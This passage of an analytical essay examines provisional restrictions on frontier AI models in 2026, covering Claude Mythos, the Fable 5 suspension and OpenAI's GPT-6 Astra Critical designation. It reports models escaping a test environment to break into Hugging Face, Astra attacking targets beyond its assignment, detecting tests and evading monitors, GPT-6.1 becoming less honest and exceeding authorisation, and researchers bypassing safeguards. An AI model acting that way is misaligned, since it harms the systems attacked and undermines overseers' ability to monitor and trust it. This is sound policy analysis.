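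GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, but restricting it seems to have done little harm. The restriction lasted nine months, and researchers who needed the larger models could get them through partnerships. Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival institute that had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Some people took later warnings less seriously, possibly because of that fanfare.

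### Claude Mythos Preview

There was much less doubt about Claude Mythos Preview's abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched pieces of software, which Opus 4.6 had never done. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete attack by morning.

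Luck can't plausibly explain a jump from 2 to 181. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to combine such pieces into a complete attack worried them most. Nobody knew how much damage criminals would do with the model, or how much defenders would gain.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered up to 100 million dollars in free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It made selling models of this class widely conditional on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model. According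 to the model's system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic chose this level of restriction by judgment.

Outsiders could check very little of this, because vendors had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of their findings to prove later that they had them in April, but that didn't help anyone who doubted them at the time. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate, and that the role of humans in its discoveries wasn't clear.

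Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests and had caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is very weak evidence of safety. In the running example, even a dangerous model has only a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a year, so two months without one after a launch should lower the odds that the model is dangerous by less than 1 percent.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked alike partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both had scored near the maximum on several of the tests.

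Those benchmarks mostly measure building attacks from known flaws. Finding the flaws is a separate skill, and the review found weaker evidence of improvement there. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When Mythos Preview searched curl, which is heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't "just hype", and that its main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it made fewer false reports and could better identify which flaws mattered.

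The review supports restricting access to the model, because the ability to build working attacks mostly helps criminals. It also suggests that the restriction would stay useful until around November, when other companies would match Mythos Preview if they kept to the trend. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many would match it within 6 to 12 months.

In that announcement, which added about 150 organisations to the programme, Anthropic also said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, on the grounds that its safeguards were now "robust enough".

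Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all the safeguards, without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

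Anthropic may have finished the work that week. But it had never published how much resistance to jailbreaks would be enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met its standard or lowered it. In April, Anthropic had named the kind of evidence that would justify lifting the limit, which was more than OpenAI had done in 2019, but a numerical threshold would have been better.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

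On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

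Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models, as a confirming test should. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If harmless models produce a result as readily as dangerous ones, its likelihood ratio is about 1. The report still deserved some weight, because a filter with one known hole is more likely to have others. It would have justified more testing and a quick repair, the least disruptive steps on the ladder. The government chose a step near the top, based on what Anthropic describes as verbal evidence of one narrow trick, though it may have had reasons it didn't share.

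The government lifted the restriction in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that the government first restored some access to Mythos 5, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with it on the risks. The rest of the controls ended on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and government researchers had tested it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

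Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic is an interested party, but the argument is sound as long as every model has such jailbreaks. The company has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Officials and companies could then agree beforehand which scores call for a repair and which for a suspension. The Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first criterion.

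### Weights that nobody can recall

Everything so far depends on being able to reverse a release, and a developer can't recall published weights. Even a cautious release plan can fail if the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

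In the running example, a month of waiting costs 17 million dollars, and publishing the weights puts the whole 20 billion at stake. If a month-long test would settle whether the model is dangerous, waiting for it is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 17 million / 20 billion, or about 0.08 percent. This threshold is twelve times stricter than the 1 percent bar for a hosted model. After one alarm and one clean retest, the probability is 0.3 percent, so the developer could offer the model on its own servers but shouldn't publish the weights. A second independent clean result would bring the probability down to about 0.04 percent, which is low enough to publish them.

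The tests also have to be harder, since anybody with the weights can train the model further. OpenAI reported in November 2019 that people could adapt GPT-2 for misuse in this way. Publishing the smaller versions first was a sensible response. OpenAI couldn't take any of them back, but it could learn something from each release about how people would use the next.

Suppose a company offers a new model on its own servers and plans to publish the weights two weeks later. It has removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This is a better precaution for published weights than a filter, because it weakens the ability itself, though others may be able to train some of it back. The model scores 80 percent on a hacking test, and would have scored 90 if the company had left the material in. Its predecessor scored 30, so the precaution undid a sixth of the gain. (These figures are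 invented too.)

One score can't show that the model is dangerous, and a sixth may matter more than it sounds if the company removed the most harmful skills. But a jump from 30 to 80 is enough early evidence to justify a second test before an irreversible step, and two weeks is very little time to run one. Withholding the weights still keeps some capability from attackers if nobody can yet download anything as good. The company could argue that stronger closed models are already on sale, but those come with monitoring and filters.

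### Limits that outlive their reason

One objection to provisional limits is that they tend to stay in place. A restricted model earns less and its developer will soon have a newer one to sell, so the developer has less reason to pay for more tests. Officials may also be blamed if they lift a limit and something goes wrong, while few people will notice if they keep one that was never needed.

Provisional restrictions have a mixed record so far. The limit on GPT-2 ended after nine months and the suspension of Fable 5 after 18 days. But the new filter that helped end the suspension also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so part of the restriction remains even though Anthropic considered the alarm mistaken. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest Mythos model as available only to vetted organisations, eight months after the first version. Access expanded from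 about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. This now looks more like a licensing system than a temporary measure. That may be the right arrangement for these abilities, but Anthropic should then defend it as a lasting restriction, with stronger evidence than a first alarm.

How long a limit will last also affects how much evidence it needs at the start. Suppose rivals catch up after a year, so that gating the model prevents no further harm, but the developer keeps the gate for three years. The cost triples to 600 million dollars while the benefit stays at 20 billion, so the break-even rises from 1 to 3 percent, and the alarm at 2.2 percent would no longer justify the gate. A company or government that can't commit to ending a limit should therefore demand more evidence before imposing one.

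The most useful commitment is an expiry date for the restriction, with a default for what happens then. On that date, a hosted model would move one step down the ladder of restrictions unless somebody makes a new case for keeping it where it is. This default would apply only if the developer had run the promised tests, since otherwise it could get the limit lifted by doing nothing. If the developer plans to publish the weights, they should stay private by default until the test results are in.

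## The GPT-6 Astra decisions of August and September 2026

OpenAI restricted work on its upcoming model Astra on 7 August 2026 without setting an expiry date, but the provisional period lasted less than four weeks. On 1 September, the company confirmed the concern that had prompted the restrictions. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and reserved the most advanced hacking functions for approved users.

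### What Critical means

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Given suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

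High, the level below Critical, includes automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. At Critical, OpenAI worries that one person could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, so two careful evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had broken into "many" systems.

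From development onwards, a Critical model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For cybersecurity, the framework also requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough for a Critical model.

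OpenAI can act before it has proof. Its rules for development also cover models that it forecasts will reach Critical, and it has to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. The framework therefore already provided for a result like the one in August, but it set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

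### The warning of 7 August

Over a few days in early August, internal tests of Astra showed a large advance in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, after experts had added their assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

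The announcement gave no scores, so outsiders couldn't judge how strong the evidence was. They also couldn't measure what was lost by delaying the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration it planned a delay. But the original launch date was unclear, so nobody outside the company can say how many days the launch slipped.

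Weak evidence was enough to justify this step because the step mainly inconvenienced OpenAI's own staff and the company could reverse it at any time. A company with a rule-in standard would probably have carried on until about 1 September. For more than three weeks, it would have been running a model that could break into hardened systems, with security designed for weaker models. In July, other OpenAI models had already escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

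### Which delays the capability evidence caused

On 18 August OpenAI described a much wider slowdown and attributed it to the Hugging Face break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra. Its statements of 18 August and 1 September allow most of the delays to be separated by cause.

| What OpenAI held back | Main cause | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Break-in | Case by case, some of it fairly quickly |
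| Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including Astra | Break-in | After two weeks |
| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Capability evidence | Case by case, with many tasks still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Both, plus concern about alignment | 28 August |
| Public release of Astra | Capability evidence | 3 September |

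The two-week pause, which got most of the attention, is poor evidence that OpenAI will stop training because of an early capability result. On 1 September OpenAI linked the pause to the break-in, an actual security failure. The capability evidence explains the extra security around Astra and the later release.

OpenAI itself blurred the distinction when it said, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also overstated the company's finding. It reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but the company's own statement that day still said only that the model "may meet" the threshold.

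Alignment was another reason to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's decision and described pacing as taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however many weeks that takes. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom also thought the effort was legitimate, but warned that its length would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

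Both comments bear on the run that restarted on 28 August. OpenAI wrote that it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, which is the kind of condition Toner had in mind. But the restart came four days before the company declared Astra Critical, and the framework called for a halt until a Critical standard existed. The 1 September statement does require safeguards at this level to stop malicious users from attacking hardened systems with the model, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. These aims are sensible, but the statement gives no threshold for meeting either. OpenAI may well have followed its rule, though the public can't check.

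### From a perfect score to a demonstration

The confirming tests compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for hacking, which the company had rated High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores on two public benchmarks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the other tests. The score for the rebuilt test comes from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account.

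| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from 41 known flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt | The same for 20 recently disclosed flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Build attacks from 869 known flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 targets, nearly all through unknown flaws | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 | 34 |

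The perfect score on ExploitBench was weaker evidence than it looked, because Astra's training data may have included descriptions of the flaws. All 41 are old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

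Astra's score fell by 61 points on the new version, while the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell by 67. Leaked answers may have helped both models on the old test, and the new flaws may be harder. The scoring may also differ, since ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full success. Whatever caused the drops, the old test was too easy to show how far ahead Astra was. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the old test and 3.4 times as high on the new one.

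Twenty flaws is still a small sample. If each counts as one independent result, the 95 percent interval around Astra's score of 39 percent runs from about 21 to 60 percent. More fundamentally, no score on this test could have shown that Astra met the Critical threshold, because the test covers known flaws in one piece of software, while the threshold concerns unknown flaws in many. A more informative result came by accident during the test, when Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks.

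OpenAI's experts then tested Astra directly for the capability the threshold describes. They gave it a goal, ordinary research tools and the source code of widely used, hardened software. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the model.

Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of the products and reported the flaws to their maintainers.

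A working attack on the current version of a hardened browser is much stronger evidence than any benchmark score, because a model without the ability would almost never produce one. A direct demonstration like this can replace several positive tests on the ladder of restrictions described earlier.

Astra's successes in Irregular's tests included previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to 35 percent. Irregular's tests are therefore stronger evidence that Astra meets the "many" part of OpenAI's definition than the "hardened" part, for which OpenAI's own tests are stronger. Together, the tests make a good case that Astra meets the definition. A company that wanted to stay below Critical could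 still have pointed to the gap between them, and OpenAI deserves credit for not doing so.

Most of these tests dealt with single programs, so they bear mainly on the first half of OpenAI's definition. The closest evidence on the second half came from another set of Irregular's tests, which consisted of ten long hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of them at least once, with an average success rate of 59 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. These results don't show that Astra could devise a new strategy against a hardened target, but a model has to meet only one of the two conditions to count as Critical.

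As with Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders mostly had to rely on the developer's account of what the model could do. The system card summarises Irregular's findings, but OpenAI wrote the card.

### What a false alarm would have looked like

The early signal was correct, but one correct alarm is little evidence of how reliable such alarms are. A company that said "we cannot rule it out" about every model would also have been right about Astra. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models as High, so it has raised only one alarm at the Critical level, which was confirmed.

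OpenAI would have needed good evidence that Astra lacked the capability to call the restriction a false alarm. That evidence might have been a score on the rebuilt test no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, together with several long expert-led attempts that failed to produce a working attack. OpenAI did not say on 7 August which results would clear the model.

An unclear outcome was probably more likely than a clear one. If Astra had never adapted its attack to the official version of the browser and had found nothing in the operating system, OpenAI would have had a perfect score on a test with leaked answers, a middling score on 20 new flaws, an attack on a weakened browser, and Irregular's finding of no success against fully hardened targets. Astra would have counted as High under a rule-in standard, while under a rule-out standard the restriction would have stayed, possibly for months, and nobody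 could have said with confidence that it was a mistake. The provisional period was short largely because the confirming evidence was so clear, and the next company to raise such an alarm may not get evidence as clear.

OpenAI can still clear models at this level. On 22 September it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and rated both High in cybersecurity. The warning for Astra therefore did not carry over to every later model, unlike the biology warning in 2025.

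### Release two days after the designation

On 1 September OpenAI declared its first Critical model, and on 3 September it put that model on general release. In OpenAI's framework, "Critical" means that a model needs stronger safeguards, not that it is too dangerous to release. OpenAI had been working on those safeguards since at least 7 August, so the 27 days between that date and the release are a better measure of its haste than the two days after the declaration.

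Confirming that a model is dangerous raises the standard its safeguards have to meet. In the running example, gated access removed 80 percent of the expected loss from a dangerous model, which was good enough when the probability of danger was 2.2 percent. Once the danger is certain, withholding the model for a year is better, because it prevents another 4 billion dollars in losses for an extra 1.8 billion in costs. Gated access would then have to remove about 89 percent of the loss to be the better choice. So after 1 September the case for release depended almost entirely on how well the safeguards worked.

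OpenAI had fairly good evidence on misuse. The gate makes a large difference to what users can get. Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks asking for a working demonstration of a flaw with ordinary access, compared with 92 percent with access for approved defenders. Four outside firms tried to get around the safeguards, and none found a way that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

The model's own refusals are less reassuring. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of hacking requests disguised with known kinds of jailbreak, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would succeed at least once 83 percent of the time. The test left out the filters around the model, which are meant to catch such failures. But OpenAI's searches had also found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build attacks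 even with its protections in place, and OpenAI had to add further protections against them.

The evidence about what Astra might do by itself was weaker. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, and it did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's tests. In one test, the models faced nearly impossible hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking a system outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

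Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days. In up to half of Apollo's samples, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. The company deserves credit for publishing this on launch day, but the finding is awkward for a release that relies on monitoring as a second line of defence. Six days later, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a clean record in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

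The framework can't settle whether all this was enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected to the 2025 version because its sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how sure OpenAI has to be that they work. The author concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". "Sufficiently minimize" could mean 89 percent or 99.9 percent, and OpenAI decides which. (It justified the release by the strength of its safeguards, and not by the clause that lets it relax them if a rival releases a comparable model.)

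Outsiders also had almost no time to object. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that on 1 September the company would say only that the model was coming soon. The full system card appeared on the day of release. Publishing it two weeks earlier would have let independent experts check the argument while their findings could still change the decision.

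On balance, the release seems defensible on misuse grounds, because OpenAI restricted access to the most dangerous functions and could tighten those restrictions later. Part of the burden fell on users, since OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security. Two more weeks of outside testing would have been most useful for assessing the model's own behavior.

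### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because the model had become less honest and more likely to exceed what users had authorised, not because of any new dangerous capability.

A single test can show that a model has a capability, but it is weaker evidence of how the model usually behaves. A model that breaks into a hardened browser once has shown that it can, and it can't fake that result. Good behaviour is easier to fake, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A single bad action is also weak evidence, since every current model sometimes oversteps. How often a model does so in ordinary use matters more, and that depends heavily on the situation, as the UK institute's change of instructions showed.

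Serious lapses are also so rare that measuring them takes a very large sample. Before the September release, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. At those rates, a test of 1,000 tasks would have produced about one flag for each model, too few to tell the models apart. Astra's rate would still mean more than 600 serious lapses per million tasks of this kind.

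OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could take over hardened systems, but withheld GPT-6.1 for being less honest. These decisions are consistent because gated access keeps a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it, but does much less to protect approved users from a model that misleads them or exceeds their instructions. Withholding GPT-6.1 also did little harm to customers, who already had GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement between the two versions. When a good substitute is already on sale, fairly weak evidence of worse behaviour is enough to justify withholding the new version.

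Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or scrapped it. A delay would be provisional, so OpenAI should be able to say what level of honesty would end it. The company needs no such test if it scrapped the model, since that decision would be final.

GPT-6 Astra remained available in the meantime, and by December the public could also use a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. On 29 September, the day after the decision, OpenAI added a new product called dots to the system card. Dots are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. A model that goes beyond what its user has authorised is especially risky in an agent that works for hours without anybody watching.

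## Who applies the threshold, and what keeps it from moving

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests for Astra, judged the results, decided when to launch and paid for the delay. Anthropic and Google are in the same position with their own models. This arrangement does little harm when the evidence is clear, because a company that ignored a working attack on a hardened browser would struggle to explain itself. But ambiguous evidence has several reasonable interpretations, and a company can choose the one that suits it without lying.

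### Small choices that add up

In the running example, whose inputs are invented, one alarm raised the probability of danger to 2.2 percent. Gated access was worthwhile above 1 percent, so the developer should have restricted the model. Now suppose someone who wants to launch the model revisits those inputs.

| Input | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger before the test | 0.5% | 0.4% |
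| Share of safe models the test flags | 20% | 25% |
| Cost of a year of gated access | 200 million dollars | 260 million |
| Share of the loss it removes | 80% | 70% |

With the revised inputs, the probability after the alarm is 1.4 percent and the break-even is 1.5 percent, so the developer should release the model. None of the four changes would have reversed the decision alone, and an executive could defend each of them. Reversing a decision this way is much harder when the evidence is strong. After a demonstration 100 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the probability would be 33 percent with the original prior and 29 percent with the lower one.

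A company can underestimate a model without meaning to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because it had underestimated what the model could do, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring that OpenAI now requires uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Underestimating a model therefore saves money until something goes wrong, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company made an honest mistake or let the savings influence its estimate.

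### Honest and convenient revisions

Companies have to revise their thresholds, since the first versions were often poor. But a company can also move a threshold because its next model is about to cross it.

When a developer revises its rules just before a launch, the timing is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because people tend to discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it. OpenAI published its current framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 model the next day. The new version no longer tracked persuasion, for which the old one had set a Critical threshold. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing.

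OpenAI's reason would apply equally well whatever o3 had scored, which counts in the company's favour. A reason that became attractive only after a model had done well on the test would be much more suspect. But OpenAI also chose the definition of severe harm.

A harder case is Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, which the company revised on 26 May 2026. Two weeks later, it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it judged to be below the revised threshold. In its policy's changelog, Anthropic explains only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". This judgment made little difference, because Anthropic added protections against new weapons anyway, but the changelog doesn't show whether the models would have crossed the old threshold.

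When a company revises its threshold, the most useful thing it could publish is an assessment of its latest model under both the old wording and the new. This would show readers whether the revision had changed the outcome. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to their framework, and that document could easily include both assessments.

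Anthropic's changelog shows that the company has both tightened and loosened its policy. Among other changes, it added thresholds for AI research and for help to state weapons programmes, and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of management, request outside reviews. It also dropped its sixfold safety margin, tested less often and exempted some insiders from its security standard. It mostly loosened requirements that already applied or soon would, while the new thresholds concerned abilities that its models did not yet have. An honest company could produce this pattern, because it learns most about the rules it is using. It would be more reassuring if some revisions had made the next launch harder.

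OpenAI did better on this count with Astra. In August 2026, it was already planning to rewrite its framework and had said only that the model might meet the Critical threshold. It applied the 2025 definition of Critical rather than finishing a new one first, and on 1 September it declared that Astra met the threshold.

### Scoring the frameworks

If a threshold is vague, a company can reinterpret it without having to move it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51 percent.

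| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of each company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |

Governance could improve fastest, because good examples already exist. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic had documented a position similar to a dedicated risk officer. Even the companies' combined best practice is poor at defining acceptable risk and turning it into thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

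Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has adapted its commitments or backed away from them. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measure risk relative to competitors.

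The study scored companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. It checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and its benchmark came from earlier work by one of its authors. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that scored 34 percent. The finding about risk tolerance is harder to dismiss than the rankings because anyone can check that the frameworks give no number for it.

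### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A rival's behaviour can be a legitimate reason to relax a safeguard. If criminals can already use an equally capable, unrestricted model, restricting access to a second one prevents much less harm, so it takes stronger evidence to justify the restriction.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

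The conditions are better than the criticism suggests, since the last one prevents OpenAI from being less careful than a careless rival. But OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and the condition about overall risk is easier to meet when the rival has behaved worse.

Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further because it allows weaker safeguards even if no rival has released anything. Its first policy allowed them only in an "extreme emergency", and its second allowed them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. According to GovAI, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards under the old policy and could lower them if others didn't match them, but it now starts with weaker ones and adds the stronger ones if others adopt them too or if it has a clear lead.

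Anthropic presents this as the answer to a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from every developer's models, so one company's restraint removes only part of it. If that company falls behind, it also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the least careful developers set the pace of development.

The argument depends on rivals continuing development, and Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic each slowed down for some weeks without a binding agreement, and neither visibly lost its place at the frontier. The argument therefore seems weak as a case against short delays, though it could still be right about a year-long pause.

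An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

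Both promises require strong evidence about other companies before Anthropic has to hold back. Suppose there are four relevant competitors and Anthropic is 90 percent sure that each one's safeguards are adequate. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all four are adequate is only 66 percent, so the second promise probably wouldn't apply. Ambiguous evidence about rivals therefore leaves Anthropic free to proceed. But the policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and the company's November delays show that it sometimes will.

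### A broken promise or an honest correction

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, at first disliked Anthropic's new policy, mainly because it dropped the company's commitment to pause. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that others would follow. After studying the policy more closely, they viewed it more favourably. Anthropic had kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports, and they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise nobody would carry out. They still objected that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

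They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, at a time when the announcement did not clearly oblige it to stop anything. That fits their explanation. It is only one case, but a company is probably more willing to declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are milder.

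In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better than silently breaking the commitment later, but argues that the change still broke promises people had relied on. His evidence includes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that the company should still be held to account.

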